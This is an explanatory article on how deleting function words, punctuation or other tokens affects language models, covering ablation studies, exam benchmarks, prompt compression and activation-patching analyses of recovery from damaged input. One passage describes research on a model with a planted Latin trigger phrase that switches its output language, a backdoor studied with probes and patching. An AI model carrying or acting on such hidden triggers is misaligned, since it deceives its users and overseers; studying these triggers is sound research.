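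The percentages are also shares of a small reduction in perplexity. Increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 percent, and a function word 500 tokens back accounts for a small share of that. An ablation that removes 55 percent of the usable information raises perplexity by a little over 2 percent.

### The same deletions without retraining

O'Connor and Andreas then repeated several of the ablations using the approach of Khandelwal and colleagues. They trained one model on intact text and altered the context only at test time. During training, they randomly replaced some of the earlier context with padding so that the model would not encounter padding for the first time in testing. Shuffling words within three-word groups, or shuffling those groups within sentences, did relatively little harm at mid range. But deleting words by class now hurt considerably,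 although it had removed little or no usable information when the models could train on the altered text.

Performance can therefore drop because information is lost or because the input is unfamiliar, and a test on a finished model measures both effects together. To separate them in the invented example, suppose a model trained on ordinary text has a loss of 3.08 when a researcher deletes the distant function words at test time, which is 0.08 higher than with the full text. The model trained on such deletions has a loss of 3.02, so about 0.02 of the increase comes from lost information and the other 0.06 from input the ordinary model never learned to read.

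This split is only approximate, because the retrained model is a different model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that the information a model relies on need not match the information in its data. If two features carry the same information and a researcher deletes the one the model uses, a retrained model can use the other and score just as well. A model trained without "by" might learn to infer from the nouns who opened the bridge, even though the original model relied on "by". O'Connor and Andreas show that distant function words are largely dispensable for prediction, but their result doesn't establish that a normally trained transformer ignores them.

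The retrained result is more relevant to someone designing a model with a compressed memory of old text, since they can train the model on the compressed form. If someone instead strips words from the input of an existing model, the test-time result is more relevant because it includes the effect of the model's unfamiliarity with stripped text.

### Function words inside the sentence

Function words matter much more at close range, and retraining doesn't make up for their absence there. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained GPT-2 small on English Wikipedia with every determiner, preposition, conjunction and auxiliary removed. They then tested whether the model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than paired ungrammatical ones. They removed the same words from the test sentences and left out the types of pair that depend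 on a function word, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun.

The model chose correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for a model trained and tested on normal English. Guessing gives 50 percent, so removing function words eliminated about half of the above-chance performance. Unfamiliar input can't explain the drop, because the model was trained only on text without function words. The rest of the grammar is evidently harder to learn without words like "the" and "is", which mark where phrases begin and what kind they are. This doesn't conflict with O'Connor and Andreas's result, because they left the nearby text intact and measured only what the older text added.

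Yang and colleagues also tested normally trained models by either deleting function words from sentences or leaving them in place and blocking all attention to and from them. Deletion lowered accuracy more than blocking. Part of the damage from deletion therefore seems to come from removing the words' positions, which puts words side by side that are normally apart. The blocking results varied more between runs, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

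### Rare effects and average loss

The loss in these experiments is an average over many predicted words, so it could hide the cases that matter most to a reader. If the first page of the bridge article says the bridge was "not damaged", the "not" affects only a few later words, perhaps in a sentence about repairs. Deleting it would barely change the average, even if the model then got the article's central fact wrong.

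In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used old books to test a transformer with 490 million parameters and a context of about 8,000 tokens. Shuffling the distant text or replacing it with a passage from another book hardly changed the overall perplexity, as long as the last 2,000 tokens stayed intact. But the model did use some distant words: when a word in the target had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, deleting the earlier occurrences made it harder to predict. In one novel, they also changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" about 2,300 tokens before the next heading. The model's loss on the "V" of the real Chapter V rose by more than 10, so it had evidently been using the earlier heading to predict the next number. A change that large on one token has almost no effect on an average over 220,000 tokens.

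A few samples of generated text in O'Connor and Andreas hint at the same problem. Each model continued a Wikipedia biography of the actor Daniel Radcliffe from the middle of a sentence about a *Harry Potter* film, with the last 256 tokens intact. The model with full context wrote about a "Potter film", while the model whose older context contained only nouns called it an "animated film". One sample per model proves little, but a mistake like this would barely affect perplexity.

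O'Connor and Andreas warn that the same analysis might give very different conclusions for question answering or summarisation. Researchers disagree about how well long-context perplexity predicts performance on such tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which different models' perplexity on long texts didn't match how well they understood those texts. It also cites a later study in which the two were correlated, but that study compared versions of a single model, LLaMA2-7B, whose context had been extended by different methods. Perplexity may be a fair guide when the models are otherwise alike, as they were for O'Connor and Andreas, but the LLaMA2-7B study didn't involve deleting words.

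### Larger models

The full experiment trains a separate model for each deletion, and nobody appears to have repeated it with large language models. Cost is a likely reason, since O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs. That was feasible with a small transformer and 103 million words. They got largely the same results when they doubled the altered text to 1,024 tokens, but that length is still short by current standards.

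*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) is the closest follow-up and concerns word order. Barenholtz had Llama-3.1-8B predict 30-token stretches of text after up to 1,024 tokens of context, either intact or scrambled, and checked the pattern with Mistral-7B. In all ten collections of writing and speech, intact order still gave some benefit at distances approaching 1,000 tokens. The benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance.

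This main measure scrambles the nearby words along with the distant ones. Barenholtz therefore also scrambled one distant band at a time and left everything nearer intact, which is closer to what Khandelwal and colleagues did. Word order within the band still helped at every distance, although the benefit shrank faster with distance. The LSTM was not sensitive to word order beyond 50 tokens, so these larger transformers seem to respond to details of distant text that did not affect the older model.

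It is unclear how much of that response reflects lost information, because Barenholtz altered the text only at test time and the model may also be reacting to unfamiliar text. As a control, he ran the same procedure on random tokens and found almost no difference between the original and scrambled versions, which shows that the procedure doesn't produce the pattern from every input. But shuffling makes ordinary prose stranger without making random text any stranger, so the control can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of lost information.

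Two studies deleted words from the input of pretrained large models and scored the models' answers. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing stop words lowered accuracy on BABILong, a test that scatters a few relevant facts through as many as 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), removing "the" made almost no difference overall but did more harm in long-context tasks. These results may be compatible with O'Connor and Andreas's finding that distant function words were almost useless, because neither study retrained its models and both deleted words throughout the text, including in the sentence that held the answer.

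A decisive experiment would train a current model further on texts whose older parts lack function words, then ask it some questions whose answers depend on a missing word and some whose answers don't. Further training takes much less computation than training from scratch. If the model recovered on the questions that don't depend on a missing word, unfamiliarity had caused its earlier errors on them. Training could not restore the information lost when a word such as "not" is deleted, so it could not fix errors caused by that loss.

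## Deleting function words from questions and prompts

A function word 500 tokens back does little to help a model predict the next word. Deleting the function words from an exam question is a harder test, because the question is short, most of its words matter to the answer, and no intact text remains nearby to make up for the missing words.

### Choices in the procedure

Researchers can identify the function words to delete with a fixed list or a part-of-speech tagger. A list matches words by spelling alone, so the noun in "a can of paint" is removed along with the auxiliary "can". If the program ignores capitals, it also removes the "A" from "vitamin A" and the "US" from "US exports". A tagger, which labels each word as a noun, determiner and so on based on its use in the sentence, avoids most of these mistakes but makes others.

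Yang and colleagues combined the two. They collected the determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliaries from two sets of sentences with checked grammatical labels, then discarded rare words and errors, which left 116 words. They excluded pronouns because deleting "she" removes a participant in the event as well as a piece of grammar. The list omits "not" but includes "no", "neither" and "without", so deletion turns "without damage" into "damage".

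Ready-made lists treat negation even less consistently. Nothman and colleagues found that the list in Weka, a machine-learning package, includes "not" and "has" but not "hasn't". Deleting the listed words would therefore remove the negation from "The bridge has not reopened" but could leave it in "The bridge hasn't reopened". Several other lists include "hasnt" but omit "hadnt". Some lists also contain content words. The list in the popular scikit-learn library included "system", and deleting that word would damage questions in a computing exam.

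Researchers next decide what, if anything, to put in place of the function word. Deleting it outright makes the words on either side adjacent. Replacing it with a placeholder keeps its position but hides the word. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also keep the word in place and block attention to and from it.

The program must also edit only the intended part of the prompt. A multiple-choice prompt usually contains an instruction, a question and several lettered options, and a program that doesn't separate them could delete the letter of option A as if it were an article. Deleting punctuation can change the meaning as much as deleting words, since removing every mark turns "3.5" into "35" and "−2" into "2".

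### Two sentences that become one

Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, asked 1,100 volunteers to retell the story of Cinderella and used language models to trace how each retelling moved from one idea to the next. They stripped the punctuation but kept the stop words, and gave this pair of sentences as an extreme example of what deletion can do:

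- "Cinderella looked for a slipper hidden in the castle"
- "Cinderella looked at a slipper hidden by the castle"

Once a program deletes the stop words, both sentences become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". In the first sentence she is still searching, and in the second she can see the slipper. If the two originals are equally common, no person or model that reads only the shortened string can do better than 50 percent on the question "Has she found it?"

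Nour and colleagues had another reason for keeping the stop words, which made up about half the words in their data. Developers don't normally remove stop words from a language model's training text, so a model might handle stripped input badly even when the meaning is preserved. They suggested this but didn't test it.

### How much context a "the" holds

*LLM-Microscope* gives a different reason to expect harm from deletion. As a transformer reads a text, it builds up a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, called a hidden state. The hidden state for "the" in "damaged in the flood" reflects the words before it as well as "the" itself. The researchers wanted to know how much of the earlier text they could recover from a single token's hidden states. Their procedure has four steps:

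1. Run a text through the model and collect the hidden states of one token from all the layers.
2. Combine them into a single vector with a small trainable network.
3. Give only that vector to a second, trainable copy of the model, which tries to reproduce all the text before the token.
4. Score the attempt by its loss, C = −log P(earlier text | vector).

A low C means that the token's hidden states contain a lot of information about the preceding text. The researchers trained the system on short stories, textbook passages and code, then applied it to fragments of Wikipedia articles. In every model they tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average loss, and nouns were among the words with the highest. The researchers suggest that models use determiners and punctuation to gather the meaning of the text so far.

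The hidden state at "the" may be full of context simply because the model needs it to predict the next word. After "the", the model has to predict a noun, and the right noun depends on what the whole passage is about. After a noun, the next word is often "was" or "in", which the model can predict from grammar alone. A second network's success in recovering the context from "the" doesn't show that the original model uses it when processing later words.

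### Exam questions without stop words

The same researchers then deleted such tokens from two tests, MMLU and BABILong, and measured accuracy. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, so guessing scores 25 percent. The prompts included no worked examples. BABILong's facts are hidden in text from old books.

The researchers tested five kinds of deletion: articles ("a", "an" and "the"), punctuation, stop words, stop words and punctuation together, and whatever GPT-4o removed when asked to delete only what it could without changing the meaning.

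Llama-3-8B scored 0.430 on the original MMLU questions and 0.365 with stop words removed. Its retention is (0.365 − 0.25) / (0.430 − 0.25) = 0.115 / 0.180, or about 64 percent. With articles removed, it scored 0.415, for a retention of about 92 percent. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | R, no articles | R, no punctuation | R, GPT-4o's selection | R, no stop words | R, no stop words or punctuation |
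|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 92% | 95% | 86% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 94% | 93% | 82% | 63% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 92% | 94% | 85% | 64% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 95% | 88% | 86% | 73% | 64% |

The models began only 11 to 18 points above chance, so a one-point change in accuracy moves R by 6 to 9 points. Differences of a few points between columns therefore mean little, but the gap between articles and stop words is large in every row.

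The paper gives no chance level for BABILong, so the next table shows plain accuracy.

| Model | Original | No articles | No punctuation | GPT-4o's selection | No stop words | No stop words or punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 38.6% | 37.7% | 38.7% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 36.8% | 32.2% | 31.2% | 32.4% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
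| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 32.2% |

According to *LLM-Microscope*, the losses are especially pronounced on BABILong. This is true of punctuation, whose deletion lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points there and only about 1 point on MMLU. Full stops may matter more when they are all that separates a relevant fact from the surrounding text of a novel. For stop words, the claim holds for only two of the four models, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B lost more points on MMLU than on BABILong. Llama-3-8B did as well on BABILong without articles as with them.

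All four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none is recent. A much larger model might handle missing words better, so these results are a poor guide to how much performance a current model would lose.

### Competing explanations for the loss

The researchers explain the result by saying that models store context in stop words and punctuation, so deleting these tokens also deletes the context. A simpler explanation is that the questions depend on the meaning of some stop words. Most stop-word lists include "not", and most include prepositions such as "for" and "at", which were the only difference between the two Cinderella sentences. *LLM-Microscope* doesn't name the list it used, and its examples are "the", "an" and "and", so it is unclear whether "not" was also deleted.

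Deleting "not" would be especially harmful in a multiple-choice exam. "Which of these is not a mammal?" would become "Which of these is a mammal?", and three of the four options would now fit. A model that answered the stripped question correctly would choose one of those three and be wrong according to the original answer key.

Deleting the stop words lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 6.5 points. Lost negations could explain part of this drop, but probably not most of it. Suppose the model originally got 43 percent of the negated questions right, as it did overall, and got none of them right after the deletion. Negated questions would then have to make up about 15 percent of the test (6.5 / 43) to account for the whole drop. That seems a lot for a general exam, and the assumption that the model got none right is extreme.

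Articles ("a", "an" and "the") rarely decide the answer to an exam question, so if lost meaning explained all the harm, deleting them should do much less harm per word than deleting other stop words. If the loss of stored context explained all the harm, deleting them should do more harm per word, because determiners scored best on the reconstruction measure. Articles are very roughly a fifth of the stop words in ordinary English (two of the ten in the bridge passage). On MMLU, deleting them alone caused between 16 and 24 percent of the loss from deleting all the stop words. Deleting articles therefore seems to do about as much harm per word as deleting other stop words, which fits neither prediction well.

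If the loss depends mainly on how many words are missing rather than which ones, a third explanation is that the text looks less and less like anything the models saw in training. O'Connor and Andreas found that this kind of unfamiliarity accounted for much of the harm when they deleted words from distant context. The argument from the articles is loose, since the damage from different deletions may not simply add up, and on BABILong the articles' share of the loss ranged from nothing to almost half. But unfamiliar input could have produced most of the MMLU result even if stop words play no special role in storing context.

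A better test would delete equal numbers of articles, prepositions, negations and randomly chosen words, and have people check which answers had changed. If deleting articles did more harm than deleting random words, that would support the storage explanation.

### Letting a model choose the words

In the GPT-4o condition, the researchers tried to avoid losing meaning by telling GPT-4o to remove stop words and punctuation only where this left the meaning intact, and not to rephrase or reorder anything. Accuracy still fell in all eight comparisons, and on MMLU the models kept between 82 and 86 percent of their above-chance performance. The researchers concluded that even apparently trivial tokens matter.

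That conclusion depends on GPT-4o having deleted only words that didn't affect the meaning. But if removing every stop word would change the meaning, the instructions told GPT-4o to remove the ones that contributed least to it, and those words may still have affected the meaning.

The BABILong scores give more cause for doubt. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly worse on GPT-4o's version than on the version with all stop words and punctuation deleted. A careful partial deletion shouldn't do more harm than a complete one. The difference for Mistral-7B is only 0.2 points and could be due to chance, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B it is 1.4 points. GPT-4o had to copy out thousands of tokens and may also have dropped or altered some of the content.

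Smaller models delete more than they should. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing*, Braga, Milanese and Pasi (2025) asked five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to remove the stop words from tweets and news articles. They compared the results with the stop word list in NLTK, a widely used language-processing toolkit. On English texts, the models also removed between 13 and 30 percent of the words that weren't on the list. Some of those deletions were probably sensible, because the prompt said that stop words depend on context. But a researcher can't assume that a model asked to remove stop words has removed nothing else. GPT-4o may be more accurate than these smaller models, so its output needs a separate check.

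Braga and colleagues also removed "not" from the NLTK list before applying it to the tweets, and for the task of classifying a tweet as positive or negative, they told the models to keep the word. They were preparing text for simple classifiers that count words, and these can't distinguish "not good" from "good" once "not" is deleted.

### Altered versions of English

Besides the version of English without function words, Yang and colleagues made five versions that kept them but changed how they were used. They trained a model on each version from three random starting points.

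Their pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences came from a collection called BLiMP. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail. For example, one pair consists of "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" and the same sentence with "himself" instead of "him". For each version, the researchers altered the test sentences to match the training text.

| Version of English | What happens to the function words | BLiMP accuracy |
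|---|---|---|
| Natural | Nothing | 72.7% |
| Five words | One word stands in for all determiners, another for all prepositions, and so on | 70.9% |
| Ten times as many words | Ten invented words share the work of each real one | 69.7% |
| Moved | They leave the edge of the phrase, as in "the in garden" | 69.7% |
| Set by the next word | The following word alone determines which one appears | 67.4% |
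| Random | They keep their places, but a random one fills each place | 67.0% |
| None | They disappear | 60.7% |

Removing function words from the training text lowered a model's score by 12 points. Putting random function words in the usual places recovered 6.3 of those points. Random words don't reliably indicate what kind of phrase follows, but they still mark where one is likely to begin. Most of the remaining loss disappeared when the words were also used consistently. A model trained on a version of English with only five function words scored within 2 points of one trained on natural English.

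The score for the version without function words is lower partly because some test pairs no longer have a right answer after the deletion. The steepest fall was on irregular verbs, from 89.7 to 59.1 percent. In natural English, "Lind hid the key" is grammatical and "Lind hidden the key" is not. But deleting auxiliaries and other function words turns "Lind had hidden the key" into "Lind hidden key". This model read many sentences of that form in training, so accepting them is reasonable. The researchers removed pairs that became identical after the deletion, but pairs like this one stay different and so remained in the test. Irregular verbs are a small part of BLiMP, so they inflate the average drop only slightly.

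### Blocking attention instead of deleting

Yang and colleagues also used BLiMP to compare deletion at test time with masking, which blocks attention to and from the function words. Masking "was" in "Rebecca was criticizing him" leaves its position empty, so "Rebecca" and "criticizing" stay at their usual distance, and a model can still use that distance to work out how they are related. Deleting "was" moves every later word one position earlier, which helps to explain why deletion generally did more harm.

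This is also some evidence against the idea that models mainly store context in function words. Masking a function word makes its hidden states, and any context stored in them, unavailable to the rest of the sentence. If deletion did harm mainly by removing that stored context, masking should do about as much harm. The evidence is limited because the models were small and BLiMP sentences are too short to need much storage. The masking results were also unstable. The version with ten times as many function words had the largest average drop, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

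Models trained on natural English did depend on function words in other ways. Their performance fell more after deletion than that of models trained on any of the altered versions, and it fell least for models trained with random or unreliable function words. In the models trained on natural English, most of the attention to function words came from a few attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer) in the third and fourth layers. In models trained on most of the altered versions, this attention was spread over many more heads. A normally trained model has learned to look for function words, so it is not surprising that it performs badly without them.

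### Prompt compression

Companies that run language models usually charge by the token, and long prompts take longer to process. Prompt compression means shortening a prompt before it is sent to the model. Deleting stop words is the crudest form. Two better-known methods from 2023, Selective Context and LLMLingua, use a small language model to identify words that can be cut from a larger model's prompt.

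Selective Context scores each word by its self-information, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the small model gave it. A word with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 scores 5 bits. The method groups words into phrases, adds up their scores and deletes the phrases with the lowest totals, assuming that a reader could have predicted them. LLMLingua also deletes predictable tokens, but it compresses worked examples more heavily than the instruction and the question. It works through the prompt in segments, taking earlier cuts into account. LLMLingua-2, from 2024, replaces these probabilities with a classifier trained on GPT-4's compressions to choose which tokens to keep.

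For a sentence like "It was not damaged in the flood", probability is a better guide to which words to delete than a fixed list. The word "the" is easy to predict after "in", but "not" is harder to predict because "badly" or "repaired" could just as well have followed "was". A program that deletes predictable words would tend to remove "the" and keep "not", whereas one that uses an ordinary stop-word list would remove both.

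But some predictable words can't be safely deleted. In "Engineers had feared the worst, but the bridge was not damaged", the word "but" makes "not" much more likely. If the program deletes both words because each is easy to guess when the other is present, it leaves something close to "Engineers feared worst, bridge damaged", from which neither word can be recovered.

The savings are also smaller than a word count suggests. Function words are common, so each is normally a single token, while a rare name may take two or three. Deleting ten of the eighteen words in the bridge passage would therefore save less than 56% of its tokens, and it would not change the cost of the answer.

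Of the deletions in *LLM-Microscope*, letting GPT-4o choose what to delete is the closest to how people would compress prompts. This reduced the models' above-chance performance on MMLU by 14 to 18 percent, but the paper doesn't report how many tokens it saved, so we can't tell whether the savings justified the loss. Removing only the articles saves far fewer tokens and reduced performance by 5 to 8 percent, which is broadly in line with the 2025 study of prompt compression in which removing "the" made almost no difference overall.

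Anyone who compresses prompts can at least protect the words whose deletion is most likely to reverse an answer. The compression program can keep every "not", "n't", "no", "never", "without", "except" and "unless", whatever score it gives them, and count these words before and after compression to check that none is missing. They are a small share of ordinary text, so keeping them adds very few tokens.

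## How models recover from damaged input

The small models in the MMLU experiments kept about two thirds of their above-chance performance when stop words were removed, but scores alone can't explain how. Garg and Beck looked inside models that still answered correctly after a program had deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the prompt. They call this recovery context restoration, meaning that the model has preserved the computation it would have run on the intact text. Calling it restoration assumes an explanation, because a model can also reach the right answer without restoring anything.

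### Residual stream, activation patching and linear probes

A transformer layer calculates a change to each token's hidden state and adds it to the existing state. This running total is called the residual stream. In most transformers, part of the change comes from attention and part from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. At the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

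Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Suppose the bridge passage ends with "The mayor who opened it was called" and the model predicts "Lind".

1. Run the model on this clean text and save its hidden states.
2. Replace Lind with Berg in the passage and run the model again. It now predicts "Berg".
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one hidden state, such as the one at the mayor's name in layer 5, with the saved state from the first run.
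4. Measure how far the output moves back towards "Lind".

If the logit for "Lind" minus the logit for "Berg" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, patching has recovered (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75 percent, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two tests can disagree. If the model needs two pieces of information and both are damaged, restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer, but if either piece is enough, the answer survives damage to one of them.

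A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the text is French, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model whose developers had planted a trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Probes trained on ordinary French and English sentences classified the triggered states as English through many of the later layers. But overwriting those states with corrupted ones stopped the model from switching to French, so the states carried the signal. A probe trained on triggered prompts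 might have found it.

### Number sequences and damaged questions

Garg and Beck trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as "2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7". The training sequences were all intact. For testing, they replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the numbers with zeros or with other wrong numbers, always leaving the last number in place. When zeros replaced 10 percent of the numbers, the larger model's accuracy was 95 percent. It fell to 67 percent when they replaced 30 percent of the numbers, and to 23 percent when they replaced half.

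The models had never been trained on damaged sequences, so Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous. But these sequences are very repetitive. If the numbers rise by a constant amount, the difference between any two intact neighbours is the step, and adding it to the last number gives the answer. A model that combines evidence from many neighbouring pairs could therefore tolerate some wrong numbers without a separate repair process.

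The researchers also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA), as well as factual questions about a passage. Corruption rates ranged from 10 to 100 percent. The table shows what a 50 percent rate did to the first sentence of a science question about which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed.

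| Corruption | Example | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them. | |
| Deletion | George wants to hands rubbing. | Among the most severe |
| Replacement by random function words | an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them. | Among the most severe |
| Scrambled spelling | George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm. | Milder |
| Inserted distractors | The sentence stays intact, and "Dolphins jump water. Monkeys climb." follows it. | Mildest |

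The deletion rule removes content words as well as function words, so it does more damage than deleting only the words on a stop-word list would. Scrambling a word's spelling usually leaves it recognisable, but in one of the paper's examples it turned the year 2010 into 2100. The correct answer did not change because the question was about a percentage, but the same edit would not be safe if an answer depended on the year.

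Accuracy fell as the rate rose, most of all on the factual questions. One likely reason is that these depend on the passage, while a model can answer many of the others from parametric knowledge and the intact answer choices. After deletion, George's question still contains "hands" and "rubbing", and the choices are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion. A model could choose "dry palms" without working out the missing words. Garg and Beck acknowledge that parametric knowledge may help the pretrained models, and they use the word "spontaneous" only for the small ones.

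The 100 percent deletion condition is a useful baseline because it leaves little of a multiple-choice question except the choices. At lower deletion rates, only the amount by which a model's score exceeds this baseline is evidence that the model used the damaged question.

In the factual task, the protected answer stands out more as the damage increases. When function words have replaced most of a passage, a surviving "84%" is an obvious thing to copy. This clue evidently didn't make up for the missing text, because performance still fell most on factual questions. But scanning errors and faulty transcripts can damage the answer too, so models could do worse on naturally damaged passages.

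### Where patching has an effect

Garg and Beck patched clean hidden states into corrupted runs and measured the absolute change in the correct token's logit. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect. In the last layers, nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Clean positions still had the larger effect when Garg and Beck left the final position out of the average.

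The pretrained models showed the same sequence on all three tasks, but the shift to clean positions happened at different depths. Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process in which early layers localise the effects of repair and later layers pass them on to the final position.

Part of this pattern follows from how a transformer works. Before the first layer, the clean and corrupted runs differ only at the corrupted positions, so an early patch anywhere else can have little effect. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final position alone, so patching other positions no longer changes the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found a similar late effect when they traced how a model recalls facts, and called it "unsurprising". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also treats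 it as expected. The stage in between is more informative. Other clean positions carry most of the effect there, which shows that attention has already moved the consequences of the damage to intact tokens.

It is less clear whether this movement repairs anything. If a model had fully recovered by some layer, its clean and corrupted states there would lead to the same answer, and patching would change very little. A large effect therefore means the damage still matters at that point. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a patch that makes the correct answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. Linking the pattern to recovery would require comparing prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong, and the reported patching averages don't separate them.

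The pretrained results also leave out deletion, because patching needs the tokens in both runs to line up and deleting a word moves every later token. Garg and Beck patched the pretrained models only for replacement and misspelling.

They also tested whether recovery in the 10-layer model depends on particular attention heads, by making heads in one layer attend equally to all the available tokens. With 30 percent of the numbers set to zero, doing this to all eight heads in a layer lowered accuracy from 67 to 65 percent, averaged over the ten layers. They concluded that recovery doesn't depend on any single layer's heads. But an average drop of 2 points could hide a 20-point drop in one layer if the other nine were unaffected. Other heads can also compensate for disabled ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70 percent of a lost effect.

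### Why the corrupted baseline matters

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching with a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching with the same sentence in Italian finds those that handle the language. Neither result fully explains how the model produces the answer.

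Meng and colleagues added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with swapping the name for a similar one. With noise, the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak with swapping.

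In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean text, the attention heads that copy the answer gave 58 percent of their attention to "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" changed this to 26 percent for "Mary" and 21 percent for "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made the heads attend to "John", which was now the correct answer, so they were still working normally. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping rather than adding noise where possible, so entity swaps can be used to study how a model works as well as to test its reading.

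Kulumba and colleagues found that noise made their model produce broken text, including code fragments and repeated characters, in 6 of the 10 cases they examined. They repeated their main measurements, replacing the Latin trigger with common words such as "the" and "of". Restoring the final position at layer 3 then recovered 47 percent of the effect, compared with 1 percent under noise. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 points. Noise had therefore hidden much of the signal at an early layer, but the overall account did not change.

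Weak corruption causes a different problem for patching, because when the corrupted run still gives the original answer, there is almost nothing to restore. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that writes formulas to fit data, and found that swapping in states from other inputs often failed to stop it from choosing the sine function. Context restoration consists of cases where the model still gives the original answer, so patching is an awkward way to study it.

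Strong corruption also makes the results harder to interpret. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched states often fall outside the range a model normally produces, which can be harmless or harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that interactions distort patching estimates more as the clean and patched states differ more. Patching is therefore probably least reliable at the highest corruption rates, where most of the surrounding text is also damaged.

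Even with a good baseline, a list of important components may not be the only valid one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 subnetworks for one copying task from five models. The subnetworks had different connections but were largely interchangeable, and the paper found no reliable evidence that they computed the answer differently.

### The linearisation test

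Garg and Beck's linearisation test measures how smoothly a correct answer weakens as the hidden state moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. Let e be the corrupted state minus the clean state at the final position. Garg and Beck added a fraction α of e to the clean state, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the answer's logit. They compared this change with a straight-line prediction based on the slope at the clean state. The residual is the gap between the two.

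Here is an invented example in which the logit follows a simple curve:

| Share of e added (α) | Predicted change | Actual change | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | −2.00 | −5.00 | 3.00 |

For small steps, predictions were close whether or not the model answered the corrupted prompt correctly. For the full step, residuals were about four to eight times as large in failed cases as in successful ones, depending on the analysis. The two groups were nearly identical in the first layer and diverged in later layers.

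The researchers infer that failed prompts push the model into a region where its response is more strongly curved. They argue that these prompts didn't simply move the states further, because the ratio between the groups' residuals grew from about 2 at α = 0.25 to about 4 at α = 1. But the growing ratio doesn't rule out larger movements. If the response were quadratic, the residuals in both groups would be proportional to α², and their ratio would stay the same. The growing ratio therefore means that the response isn't purely quadratic, which could also happen if larger movements carried the state into a region where the response changes more sharply.

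The test is also partly circular. The model answered all the clean prompts correctly, so a failure means the correct token lost its lead. Failed cases will therefore tend to have larger logit changes, and a straight-line prediction can be further off when the change is larger. The residuals describe what failure looks like inside the model, but they don't show that curvature caused it.

The same caution applies to the angle between the clean and corrupted states, which Garg and Beck measured with cosine similarity (1 when the states point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles). In the 10-layer model, the similarity stayed near 0.95 in successful cases and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer in failed ones. Since the model computes its answer from the last state, similar last states should usually give the same answer.

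### Predicting failure before the answer

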